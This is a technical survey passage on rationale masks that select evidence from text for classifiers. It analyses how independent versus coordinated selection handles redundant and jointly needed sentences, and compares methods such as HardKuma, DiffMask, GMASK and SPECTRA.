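A context-conditioned mask can in fact reproduce any single selection. It only has to give a chance of 1 to every unit in the selection and 0 to the rest. Nothing is left to the draws, so it makes no difference that they are separate. Dughmi (2009), in *Submodular Functions*, a survey of how to choose good subsets, gives the general reason. Let $f(S)$ be the score of keeping exactly the units in $S$, including any charge for length. With separate chances $p_j$, the expected score is

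$$F(p)=\sum_S f(S)\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j).$$

This expected score is an average over selections, so it can't exceed the best selection's score, but it can equal that score when the chances are all set to 0 or 1 to pick that selection. A joint mask's expected score is also an average, so it has the same maximum. For one text and a fixed classifier, the best context-conditioned mask therefore scores as well as the best joint mask.

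Deciding each unit separately therefore restricts a context-conditioned mask only while the draws are random, which is mainly during training. Paranjape and colleagues, for example, draw masks at random in training but afterwards keep a fixed share of the sentences, choosing those with the highest probabilities. Lei and colleagues write that separate, context-dependent selection is "often sufficient" but cannot select phrases or avoid choosing the same word twice. These limits hold for random draws, but the claim is too strong for the finished mask, which can keep any phrase by giving each of its words a probability of 1.

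### Several copies of one finding

Redundancy is a real problem for a context-free mask, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a paper contains $n$ identical sentences, and any one of them gives the classifier all it needs. A context-free mask must give them the same chance $p$, so it keeps exactly one with probability

$$n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

The best choice is $p=1/n$. With two copies, the mask then succeeds half the time. With ten copies, it succeeds in 39 per cent of draws, keeps none in 35 per cent and several in 26 per cent. As $n$ grows, the success rate falls towards $1/e$, or about 37 per cent.

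The same limit appears in research on masked diffusion language models, which write several words of a text in one step and draw each from its own probabilities. Such a model might write "New City" when the sensible options are "New York" and "Mexico City". In *ParallelBench*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models to copy a list of $n$ items while replacing exactly one, chosen at random. They calculated that a model deciding on all positions at once would succeed with probability $((n-1)/n)^{n-1}$, which also tends to $1/e$, and their trained model matched the prediction. When the model instead took the most likely option at each position, it replaced nothing, because leaving an item alone is always more likely than replacing it. Similarly, if a mask gives each of ten copies a 0.1 chance of being kept and a reader applies a cut-off of 0.5, all ten copies disappear.

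Keeping exactly one copy is a strict standard, however, because keeping two only adds a redundant sentence, whereas keeping none removes the evidence. Suppose a mask scores 1 if it keeps at least one copy and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for each copy kept. A mask that always keeps exactly one copy scores 0.9. The table shows how close a context-free mask can come to that score.

| Copies | Chance of exactly one, at best | Chance of at least one, keeping one on average | Best expected score |
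|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Very many | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

With ten copies, the best chance of keeping each one is 0.23. The mask then keeps between two and three copies on average and misses all of them in only 8 per cent of draws. Keeping more text makes up for the lack of coordination between the separate decisions.

The 0.63 in the table is a general limit. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, studied planning problems in which the chance of each event is known but the dependence between events is not. They defined the *correlation gap* as the highest expected value that any dependence could produce from the same chances, divided by the expected value under separate draws. For functions that are *monotone* and *submodular*, the gap is never more than $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, so separate draws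 achieve at least 63 per cent of the best value. A function is monotone if adding a unit never lowers it, and submodular if a unit adds less when more units are already present. Redundant evidence fits this description. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) notes that even computing the value of the best dependence is NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast general method for finding that dependence is known.

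The 63 per cent guarantee fails when keeping a unit can lower the score. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) points out that the gap can then be unbounded with only two units. For example, a text might contain a claim and its retraction, and score 1 when only the claim is shown and 0 otherwise. If the mask keeps the claim with probability 0.01 and the retraction with probability 0.99, and keeps the claim exactly when it hides the retraction, the expected score is 0.01. With the same probabilities but separate draws, it is 0.0001. These probabilities are a poor choice, and a context-conditioned mask could set them to 1 and 0. But the example shows that the guarantee does not extend to classifiers in general, because sentences in real documents often count against each other.

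Real papers rarely repeat a sentence word for word. Two paraphrases have different embeddings, so even a context-free mask can learn to score one wording higher than the other. But it must then do so in every paper, so the other wording gets the lower score even in papers where it is the only version.

### What random draws do to training

A context-conditioned mask can give one copy a chance of 1 and the other 0, since a network that reads the text in order can tell them apart by position, but training may not find this solution. With the same score as in the table and two copies, the benefit of raising one copy's chance is 0.9 minus the other copy's chance. Starting from 0.5, both chances rise to 0.9, where the benefit is zero. One can then continue to 1 while the other falls to 0 only if the two differ at least slightly. A network that treats similar sentences alike may take a long time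 to develop that difference, and if training stops early, both copies look almost equally important. The loss in score is small in this example, 0.81 instead of 0.90.

Training that rewards uncertainty, as VMASK's does, adds a further complication, because the best chances are then never exactly 0 or 1. Let $f(m)$ now be the log-probability of the correct label under mask $m$, and $p_0$ the prior. For one document and a fixed classifier, a little algebra shows that maximising $\mathbb{E}_q[f(m)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$ is the same as minimising

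$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(m)\propto p_0(m)\,e^{f(m)/\beta}.$$

An unrestricted joint distribution over masks would match the target $p^*$ exactly. Drawing each unit's mask separately restricts $q$ to a product of per-unit distributions, so fitting $q$ to $p^*$ is a standard mean-field problem.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that a product cannot divide its probability between two well-separated alternatives. Suppose a document contains two copies of a sentence, and the target allows only "keep the first" and "keep the second". If both draws are random, the product also gives some probability to keeping both and to keeping neither, which the target doesn't allow. The product must therefore concentrate on one alternative. When each alternative is itself a product, as here, it concentrates on the one with more weight,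 even if the weights are 51 and 49 per cent. With equal weights, it can concentrate on either, and in Sheng and colleagues' experiment with two equal bell-shaped peaks, the starting point could determine which one.

The effect of deciding separately depends on $\beta$, the weight on the reward for uncertainty. Suppose a document contains two copies of a sentence, the score is 1 for keeping exactly one copy and 0 otherwise, the prior is 0.5 and $\beta=0.2$. The best context-conditioned mask with separate decisions keeps one copy with probability 0.993 and the other with probability 0.007, so it keeps exactly one in 98.6 per cent of draws. An unrestricted joint mask does so in 99.3 per cent. The scores are close, but the joint mask keeps each copy equally often, while the separate decisions nearly always keep the same one, and a second training run could favour the other. A context-free mask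 has to keep each copy with probability 0.5, so it keeps exactly one in half of draws. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, the context-conditioned mask also stays at 0.5 for both, because the reward for uncertainty outweighs the benefit of choosing.

The usual measure for the lost dependence is the *total correlation*, the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole mask:

$$C=\sum_j H(m_j\mid x)-H(m\mid x).$$

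*On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022) shows that a translation system that writes all the words of a sentence at once, even if perfectly trained, gets only the separate word probabilities right and loses all of $C$. Kang and colleagues calculate that $C=(n-1)\log_2\frac{n}{n-1}$ for replacing exactly one of $n$ items, which has the same dependence as keeping exactly one of $n$ copies. That is 1 bit for two copies, 1.37 bits for ten and never more than 1.44. For shuffling a list, the loss is 11.4 bits with ten items and grows without limit. They also prove that the smallest achievable loss never rises when the model takes more steps, and that it reaches zero when the model decides on one item at a time. By the same reasoning, a mask that decided on sentences in a few batches could avoid part of the loss from deciding on all of them at once.

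The separate probabilities of keeping each unit do not determine how much dependence is lost by masking units independently. If two sentences each have a 0.5 probability of being kept, the ideal mask might keep exactly one of them, keep both or neither, or treat them as unrelated. The loss is 1 bit in the first two cases and zero in the third. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this loss can be estimated from separate probabilities in four diffusion language models. In three of them, the best such estimate was off by about one bit, and most of its accuracy came from a simple upper bound. Similarly, a reader who sees two highlighted sentences with equal scores cannot tell whether the second repeats the first or completes it.

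### Sentences that help only together

Evidence that works only in combination causes a different kind of failure, which reading the context does not prevent. Suppose that $k$ sentences are useless individually but raise the score by 1 when the mask keeps them all, and that each kept sentence costs 0.1. Dughmi gives the rate at which the expected score changes as one chance rises, its *gradient*. It equals the average difference between keeping and hiding that unit while the other draws stay random. If all the sentences currently have chance $p$, the gradient for each is

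$$p^{\,k-1}-0.1 .$$

The first part is the probability that the other $k-1$ sentences are all visible. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

| Sentences needed | Score for keeping them all | Gradient at $p=0.5$ | Starting chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.0375 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.096 | 0.75 |

When each sentence starts with a 0.5 chance of being kept, training keeps a group of four sentences but drops a group of five. As the five chances fall, the full group appears even less often, so the gradient becomes more negative until the mask hides all five sentences. The final score is 0, although keeping them all would score 0.5. This can happen even if the network has read all five sentences and can recognise the group, because in most draws at least one of the others is missing, and keeping a sentence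 then only adds to the penalty.

The mask can represent the right answer, and training would stay there if it reached chances of 1 for all five sentences, but it has difficulty getting there from 0.5. For five sentences, starting at 0.6 or introducing the penalty gradually is enough to fix this. VMASK avoids this particular problem because its training objective has no penalty per kept word. In the same example with $\beta=0.1$, its reward for uncertainty would let all five chances rise from 0.5 to almost 1. With $\beta=1$, they would stop at 0.52, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.5 of a useless word.

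There is no theoretical counterpart to the 63 per cent guarantee for evidence of this kind. Agrawal and colleagues construct a planning problem in which each additional unit matters more when others are present, and the correlation gap grows like $2^n$. The same effect appears on a small scale with five sentences, each kept with probability 0.5. All five are visible in half the draws if the mask keeps or drops them together, but in only 3 per cent if it draws each one separately.

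A joint mask that decides on sentences in order only partly solves this. Each later sentence can have two probabilities of being kept, one that applies if the mask has kept every earlier member of the group and one that applies if it has dropped any. With all probabilities again set to 0.5 and a group of five sentences, the gradient for the last sentence is 0.056 when the first four are visible. It is positive because keeping the last sentence completes the group. The gradient for the first sentence is still −0.0375, because four random decisions follow it.

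The outcome then depends on whether the first sentence's chance of being kept falls faster than the later sentences' chances rise. With five sentences, when training follows the gradients in small steps, the first chance drops to roughly 0.4 while the later ones rise. Completing the group then becomes likely enough for the first chance to recover, and the mask ends up keeping all five. With six sentences, the first chance reaches zero before the later ones have risen far enough. Ordered decisions thus raise the largest group that training can find from four sentences to five in this example, but they do not guarantee that it finds larger ones. Making a single decision for the whole group would succeed at once, but only if the method were given the grouping in advance.

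### Keeping a fixed number of units

A simple way to make decisions depend on each other is to fix how many units the mask keeps. Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, start from separate chances and discard every draw that does not keep exactly $k$ units:

$$p\Big(m\,\Big|\,\textstyle\sum_j m_j=k\Big)=\frac{p(m)}{p\big(\sum_j m_j=k\big)}\quad\text{if } \textstyle\sum_j m_j=k .$$

A sampler can draw a mask that keeps exactly $k$ of $n$ units without redrawing until the total is right. It first builds a table of the probability of every possible total, adding one unit at a time, in a number of steps proportional to $n\times k$. It then goes through the units and draws each with a probability that depends on how many places remain. With ten identical sentences and one place, the probabilities while the place is still free are 1/10, 1/9, 1/8 and so on, up to 1 for the last sentence,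 so the mask always keeps exactly one. *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (2024) trains the same kind of distribution by trial and error, which also works when the classifier does not provide gradients.

When evidence is redundant, this kind of dependence does not lower the expected score. Qiu and Singla (2022), in *Submodular Dominance and Applications*, consider selections in which keeping one unit tends to make the others less likely to be kept, as happens when places are limited. They prove that, for any submodular score, the expected score is at least as high as it would be if each unit were drawn independently with the same probability of being kept.

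But fixing the number of sentences a mask keeps does not identify which sentences repeat each other. Suppose two sentences in a text state the same finding, a third states another, and the mask should show both findings in two sentences. If all three sentences are equally likely to be kept, a mask that always keeps two succeeds in 67 per cent of draws and shows the same finding twice in the rest. Separate draws that keep two sentences on average succeed in 30 per cent. For joint evidence, a fixed total can do worse than separate draws. If two particular sentences out of four are needed together, keeping two at random finds the pair one time in six, while a separate coin toss for each sentence keeps both one time in four.

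### What changes in a longer document

Independent masking is less likely to remove every sentence from a longer document. If a mask keeps each sentence with a probability of 5 per cent, a text of 20 sentences has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all. In a paper of 400 sentences this practically never happens, and the number kept is usually within four or five of the expected 20. Length doesn't make negation easier or harder to handle, because the words involved are close together. Cross-references can span more text in a long document, so the network needs to use more context, but the draws can still be independent.

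Adding copies of the same finding makes a context-free mask worse, but only down to the limits in the table above. Adding more findings with two copies each increases the total loss in proportion to their number, while the share lost stays the same. With ten such pairs, the best context-free mask has an expected score of 8.1 out of a possible 9, so the harm looks small when averaged over findings. But if each copy is kept with probability 0.5, the chance of keeping exactly one from every pair is only about one in a thousand, so the mask will rarely give a selection without any repetition or gap.

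The gradient for joint evidence depends on the size of the group, so a group of three sentences has the same gradient in a long paper as in a short abstract. Unrelated sentences do not enter the formula. In training, however, Chen and Ji estimate the expected score from a single random mask at each step. In a long document, hundreds of other draws affect that estimate, and the resulting noise could easily obscure a gradient as small as 0.025. The larger risk is that longer documents also spread their evidence over larger groups, as when a conclusion depends on a hypothesis, a method, a sample and several results in different parts of a paper. If each sentence starts with a 0.5 chance of being visible, every additional sentence halves the probability that the rest of the group is visible.

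## Masks that take the rest of the text into account

The calculations so far show how separate decisions can fail, but not how often they fail on real texts. Several research teams have built masks whose choices depend on the surrounding text, are coordinated with each other, or both. A few teams also tested a version without the coordination, and those tests are the best evidence of how much coordination helps in texts of ordinary length.

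### A generator with a memory

Lei and colleagues built two generators that differ in little except a memory. Both read a review forwards and backwards with a *recurrent network*, which goes through the words in order and carries a running summary along. At word $t$ this produces one summary from each direction, $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_t$. The independent generator computes the chance of keeping the word from these two summaries alone. The recurrent generator also uses $s_{t-1}$, a summary of its earlier choices:

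$$p(z_t=1\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})=\sigma\big(W[\overrightarrow{h}_t;\overleftarrow{h}_t;s_{t-1}]+b\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the mask value, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. After each draw, the generator updates the summary with the word and whether it was kept. If it has kept "ruby", it can raise the chance of keeping "red-amber", and if it has kept one "delicious", it can lower the chance of keeping the next. The summary holds only 30 numbers, and adding it increases the generator from 323,000 weights to 358,000.

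Both generators train against the same cost for a selection $z$:

$$\|\text{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the rating that the encoder predicts from the selected words. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between kept and hidden words. In the beer experiments $\lambda_2$ is twice $\lambda_1$, so a four-word phrase in the middle of a review adds a penalty of $8\lambda_1$, while four scattered words add $20\lambda_1$.

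This penalty on switching favours phrases even when each word is drawn independently. If four neighbouring words each have a 0.5 chance of being kept, the selection switches between keeping and dropping 1.5 times on average within the phrase. The independent generator can avoid the penalty only by pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1, whereas the recurrent generator can keep or drop the whole phrase at random.

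An average beer review has 145 words and therefore $2^{145}$ possible selections, far too many to add up. Lei and colleagues estimate the direction of improvement from samples, using the identity

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial\log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. They draw a few selections, compute the cost of each and make it less likely in proportion to that cost, so cheap selections gain on expensive ones. The weakness is that one number has to guide the decisions on all 145 words. A useful word can lose probability because of a bad choice elsewhere in the same draw.

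The beer data contain 1.5 million reviews with separate star ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. Ratings for different aspects are correlated, so a generator trained on smell ratings could select words about taste instead. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the correlation was weaker. They tested on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect of each sentence. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect.

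| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent generator | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The attention baseline learns a weight for each word and keeps the words with the highest weights. All three methods keep 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects.

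The recurrent generator's memory adds between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. That removes 29 per cent of the independent generator's errors for appearance and 21 per cent for smell, but only 4 per cent for palate, where there was most room to improve. Lei and colleagues give one figure per generator, and 994 reviews are hardly enough to establish differences this small. If each selection fell either entirely inside or entirely outside the right sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point for appearance and nearly 2 for palate. In the learning curves for smell, the recurrent generator improves faster, but both generators end at similar levels.

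Precision is also a poor test of whether the memory works. Lei and colleagues added it to prevent broken phrases and repeated words, but both count as correct here if they are in the right sentence.

A second comparison uses questions from the AskUbuntu forum. The task is to find earlier questions similar to a new one, and the score is mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions rank near the top. With about a tenth of the text, or seven words per question, the independent generator scored 53.6 and the recurrent one 54.6. In the runs with the best development scores, they scored 52.6 and 55.6. However, the recurrent generator kept more text each time, 11.6 against 9.7 per cent in the first pair of runs and 32.8 against 19.7 per cent in the second. On the development questions, it led by only 0.4 and 0.2 points.

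### Exact zeros without trial and error

Replacing the trial-and-error training made a larger difference than adding the memory. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced a random mask value called *HardKuma*, which can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still allows ordinary gradient training. For each word, a network that has read the whole text outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The method then draws a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

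$$k=\big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a},\qquad t=l+(r-l)\,k,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,t)).$$

The first step draws a number between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on $a$ and $b$. The second stretches the range slightly, for example from $l=-0.1$ to $r=1.1$. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

With $a=b=0.5$, a draw of $u=0.05$ gives $t=-0.09$ and a mask value of 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.58 for both, and a draw of 0.9 gives $t=1.08$ and a mask value of 1. Over many draws, 16 per cent of the mask values are exactly 0 and 21 per cent are exactly 1. Unlike the Gumbel-softmax at a positive temperature, this method hides some words completely during training. After training, each word gets 0, 1 or an intermediate value without a random draw, depending on which outcome is most likely.

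HardKuma also makes length easier to control. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of visible words is

$$\sum_i \big(1-P(z_i=0)\big).$$

Bastings and colleagues set a target for how much of the text to select, such as 10 per cent, and training adjusts the penalty on length until the expected amount matches the target. Lei and colleagues had to try several fixed penalties and see how much text the model selected with each.

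In the basic model, the network reads the text and then draws each mask value independently, so the mask is context-conditioned. For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues added a recurrent network that feeds earlier mask values into the next decision, which makes the mask joint. The expected length then has no single formula, so they estimate each term from the mask values already drawn.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1 per cent for appearance, 96.8 for smell and 89.8 for palate. The fairest comparison is with Lei and colleagues' recurrent generator, which also has a memory of earlier choices. HardKuma is 9.6 points ahead on palate, more than ten times what the memory had added there. Since both models have a memory, the lead must come from the new distribution, the training or the control of length.

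The method also helped when mask values were drawn independently. HardKuma classified single sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment with 45.8 per cent accuracy, using about 40 per cent of the words. A model trained by trial and error reached 42.2 per cent, and a classifier given the full text reached 47.4 per cent. Poor training can therefore reduce a mask's performance far more than independence does, so comparisons between masks trained in different ways are unreliable evidence about the effect of independence.

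### When keeping one copy misleads

DiffMask, the method of *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, trains small networks called gates to explain a finished classifier. A gate at layer $\ell$ reads a token's embedding and its *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the layer has computed for that token. It then draws a vote $v_i^{(\ell)}$ on whether to keep the token. The mask value is the product of the votes up to that layer,

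$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)},$$

so a single zero hides the token. The gates train to hide as many tokens as possible while the classifier's output stays within a fixed distance of the original. In place of a hidden token, the classifier receives a learned substitute.

Each gate draws its vote without receiving the votes on other tokens. At the lowest layer, a gate has only the token's own embedding, so the mask is context-free. At higher layers, the hidden states contain information from the rest of the text, so the mask is context-conditioned. The method can therefore show how far up the classifier the relevant context becomes available. For one question about where an American football team practised, a 24-layer BERT needed 13 to 16 layers before the gates could hide the irrelevant name of the team's hotel.

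De Cao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a counting task with a known answer. The input is a list of up to ten digits and a query such as "8 and 1", and a small network decides whether there are more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99 per cent of the time, and its hidden states separate the two queried digits from the others. A correct explanation must therefore give equal weight to every 8 and every 1.

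An exact search for the smallest sufficient selection keeps only a single 8, because a list with one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer as the full list. But a digit can be removable once the answer is known even though the network used it to reach that answer. De Cao and colleagues call the error of leaving out such digits *hindsight bias*. DiffMask keeps every digit when its gates have only the embeddings, and every 8 and 1 when they also have the hidden states. Its divergence from the correct weights is 0.00, where 0 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.27 for exact search.

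The gates avoid the error because they lack the information needed to make it. Every 8 has the same hidden state in this network, so the gates must treat all the 8s alike, and they have no information about the count. Hiding the 1s would be safe in lists where the 8s outnumber the 1s but would change the answer in others, so the only rule that works for the whole dataset is to keep both digits.

Drawing each mask value separately does not give this protection by itself. When De Cao and colleagues fitted separate gates to one question-answering example at a time, the result again resembled exact search. A joint mask computed from the whole list would also have enough information to keep one 8 and hide the rest.

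When several sentences in a long document report the same finding, a mask that takes the rest of the text into account can keep just one of them, which makes the rationale shorter and easier to read. But if the classifier gives more weight to a finding that appears three times, a rationale with only one of those sentences leaves out part of the basis for the prediction. A context-free mask that keeps all three would then be more faithful.

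De Cao and colleagues also tested how often gradient training finds the best selection, using sentences of up to 25 words, which are short enough for exact search. When they fitted separate gates to one sentence at a time, gradient training found an optimal selection in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for trial and error. So even in short sentences, training usually missed the best selection, although the mask could represent it.

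### Words that share a decision

Another way to coordinate words is to make a single decision to keep or drop several of them. This suits tasks that compare two sentences, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, because the evidence often lies in how a word in one sentence relates to a word in the other. Two sentences of 20 words each contain 400 such pairs, and computing the effect of every pair takes a lot of computation. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) presents GMASK, which assigns words from both sentences to groups and keeps or drops each group together.

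The contradiction between "A man sleeps" and "The man is awake" is apparent only when both "sleeps" and "awake" are visible. If the mask keeps each word independently with probability 0.5, both are visible in a quarter of the draws, compared with half if one decision with the same probability covers both words. The advantage of a shared decision grows quickly with the size of the group, as in the earlier example of five sentences.

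The closest test of grouping is the comparison between GMASK and IMASK, a version that decides on each word separately. But GMASK works only with the ten words that IMASK ranks highest, so any gain over IMASK must come from reordering those words. This preselection probably does little harm to pairs, since separate training can usually find two units that help only together. A larger group might lose some of its members before the grouping begins. Such groups are presumably rare in sentences that average between 10 and 22 words, but they are the main concern in a long document.

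For sentence pairs, Bastings and colleagues instead mask the links between words. Their classifier compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other, and a HardKuma value switches each comparison on or off. With only 8.5 per cent of the comparisons active, accuracy fell from 86.5 to 85.5 per cent on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each value is drawn separately, but the mask can still show which words belong together because each value applies to a pair of words. Masking pairs requires many more values in a long document, since a paper with 400 sentences has 79,800 pairs of sentences.

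### Choosing the whole selection at once

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, do without random draws and let the mask solve a small optimisation problem for each text. They describe the problem with a *factor graph*, a list of yes-or-no variables together with the scores and constraints that connect them. A network first gives each word a score $s_i$. The mask then maximises

$$\sum_i s_i z_i+\sum_i r_{i,i+1}\,z_i z_{i+1},$$

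while keeping no more than a fixed share of the words. The number $r_{i,i+1}\ge 0$ is a bonus for keeping two neighbours.

Suppose a review reads "not good and dull", its words score 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the mask may keep two of them. Without a bonus for keeping adjacent words, the mask keeps "good" and "dull", which total 1.4 but make a confusing explanation. With a bonus of 0.3, it keeps "not good", which totals 1.6. Guerreiro and Martins used bonuses of 0.001 or 0.005 in their experiments, which would be too small to change the result in this example. They also set the bonuses by hand, so a bonus reflects a general preference for unbroken text and doesn't show which words depend on each other.

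A strict choice of the best selection provides no gradient for training. SPECTRA therefore allows values between 0 and 1 and subtracts $\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ from the total, which makes the solution change smoothly. If the same four words share a budget of one and there are no bonuses, "good" gets 0.63, "dull" 0.23, "not" 0.13 and "and" exactly 0. Because the words share this budget, raising the score of "good" to 1.2 lowers the value of "dull" to 0.13, although the score of "dull" has not changed.

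The budget sets a maximum number of kept words, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' SIMPLE uses an exact total and *Learning to Explain* uses a fixed $k$. None of the three controls whether two kept words repeat each other. A factor graph could prevent such repetition, because one available constraint allows at most one unit from a list. Guerreiro and Martins use this constraint to link each word of one sentence to at most one word of another. To use it against repetition, someone would first have to list the sentences that report the same finding.

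They compared SPECTRA with several other masks on five datasets, with five training runs each. The table gives the average F1 score for predicting the label and, where human annotations exist, the average token F1 for agreement with them.

| Method | Film sentences | News | Film reviews | Hotels | Agreement, beer | Agreement, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, top words | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
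| Trial and error, one stretch | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

On film sentences, film reviews and hotels, SPECTRA predicts better than the masks trained by trial and error, and on news it equals the better of them. But unlike those masks, it makes no random draws, so *sparsemax* is the more useful comparison. This form of attention also avoids random draws and gives many words a weight of exactly zero, but it has neither a bonus for neighbours nor an adjustable budget. The prediction scores of SPECTRA and sparsemax never differ by more than 0.02, and each method leads on two datasets, so SPECTRA's extra structure adds no visible accuracy.

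SPECTRA's rationales match the human annotations more closely than sparsemax's. On the beer reviews, where the two methods keep about the same amount of text, agreement rises from 0.48 with sparsemax to 0.61 with SPECTRA. On the hotel reviews, sparsemax keeps only 3 per cent of the words, while SPECTRA can keep up to 15 per cent, so length alone may explain much of the difference. The annotators marked whole sentences in both datasets, which favours any method that tends to select continuous text.

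SPECTRA's main advantage is reliability. HardKuma's results vary widely between training runs, which its averages do not show. Its agreement on beer reviews ranges from 0.00 to 0.90, while SPECTRA's ranges from 0.56 to 0.68. HardKuma's best run is far better than SPECTRA's, but some of its runs ended with empty rationales.

The two trial-and-error rows come from the same trained models and differ only in the final selection. In one, the mask keeps the highest-scoring words wherever they are. In the other, it keeps the single stretch of equal length with the highest total score. Forcing the words together lowers the prediction score on every dataset, by as much as 0.19 for film reviews. It raises agreement with people on beer reviews and slightly lowers it on hotel reviews. A mask restricted to one stretch apparently misses some of the evidence in a film review because that evidence is spread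 out.

A strict limit on the number of kept units can also reduce accuracy. In the sentence-pair experiments, Guerreiro and Martins tested a demanding version in which the classifier receives information about the first sentence only through the selected links. Allowing each word at most one link gave an F1 score of 0.85 on SNLI and 0.73 on MNLI, a more varied dataset. When they also limited the total to four links for SNLI and six for MNLI, the scores fell to 0.82 and 0.68.

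The budget hardly matters for film reviews. In a single run per setting, SPECTRA scored 0.89 with 2 per cent of the words, about five words of an average review, and 0.90 with the full text. When about five words are enough, there is little scope for coordinating which words to keep, however long the text is. On film sentences, which are much shorter, the score fell to 0.58 with the same percentage.

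Finding the best selection takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the text times the budget. For a paper of 10,000 words and a budget of a fifth of the text, that is 20 million steps if the units are words and 32,000 if they are 400 sentences. On the film reviews, one pass through the training data already took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with HardKuma.

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) used SPECTRA to choose which words to replace when rewriting a text so that its label changes. They say SPECTRA performs comparably to other rationale methods and is easier to train, though two of them had developed it. They compare their method with MiCE, which masks the words that have the largest individual effect on a classifier according to its gradients. Both methods then fill the gaps with the same kind of language model.

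When half the words were masked, 93 per cent of the film reviews rewritten with SPECTRA had the intended label, compared with 83 per cent for MiCE. When 30 per cent were masked, MiCE was ahead by 1 point, and on SNLI it was ahead at both masking rates. Selecting the words together thus gave no consistent advantage over ranking them one by one.

### Favouring unbroken stretches

The method of Brinner and Zarrieß, first published in 2023, ties neighbouring words together through the way it calculates the mask. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of word $j$ is

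$$\lambda_j=\text{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of positions between the two words and the sigmoid function again gives a value between 0 and 1. With a width of 1, a word passes 37 per cent of its weight to its neighbour and 2 per cent to the word after that. With a width of 25, it passes on 96 per cent to its neighbour and still 37 per cent to a word five positions away. The training goal rewards large widths through the term

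$$\Omega_\sigma=-\alpha_\sigma\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\log\sigma_i .$$

This is a preference and not a rule, so the mask can still have a sharp edge where the classifier's output calls for one.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on long film reviews in which people had marked passages as evidence, using a BERT classifier trained without those marks. They also removed parts of the training objective one at a time. A lower sufficiency score is better.

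| Version or method | Token F1 | IoU F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| No reward for width | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| No penalty on hidden part | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

The reward for width nearly doubles the IoU F1, which counts whole passages that match those marked by a person, and slightly raises the token F1. It barely changes faithfulness, improving sufficiency by 0.008 and worsening comprehensiveness by 0.017. Even with the reward, the IoU F1 is 0.163, so most of the passages people marked have no good match.

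Shapley sampling adds the words of a text in random order and scores each by the change in the classifier's output. It has the best faithfulness scores in the table and the worst match with human passages. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the two faithfulness measures work much like this method, which gives it an advantage. Even so, these results give no evidence that a classifier relies on continuous passages as much as people do.

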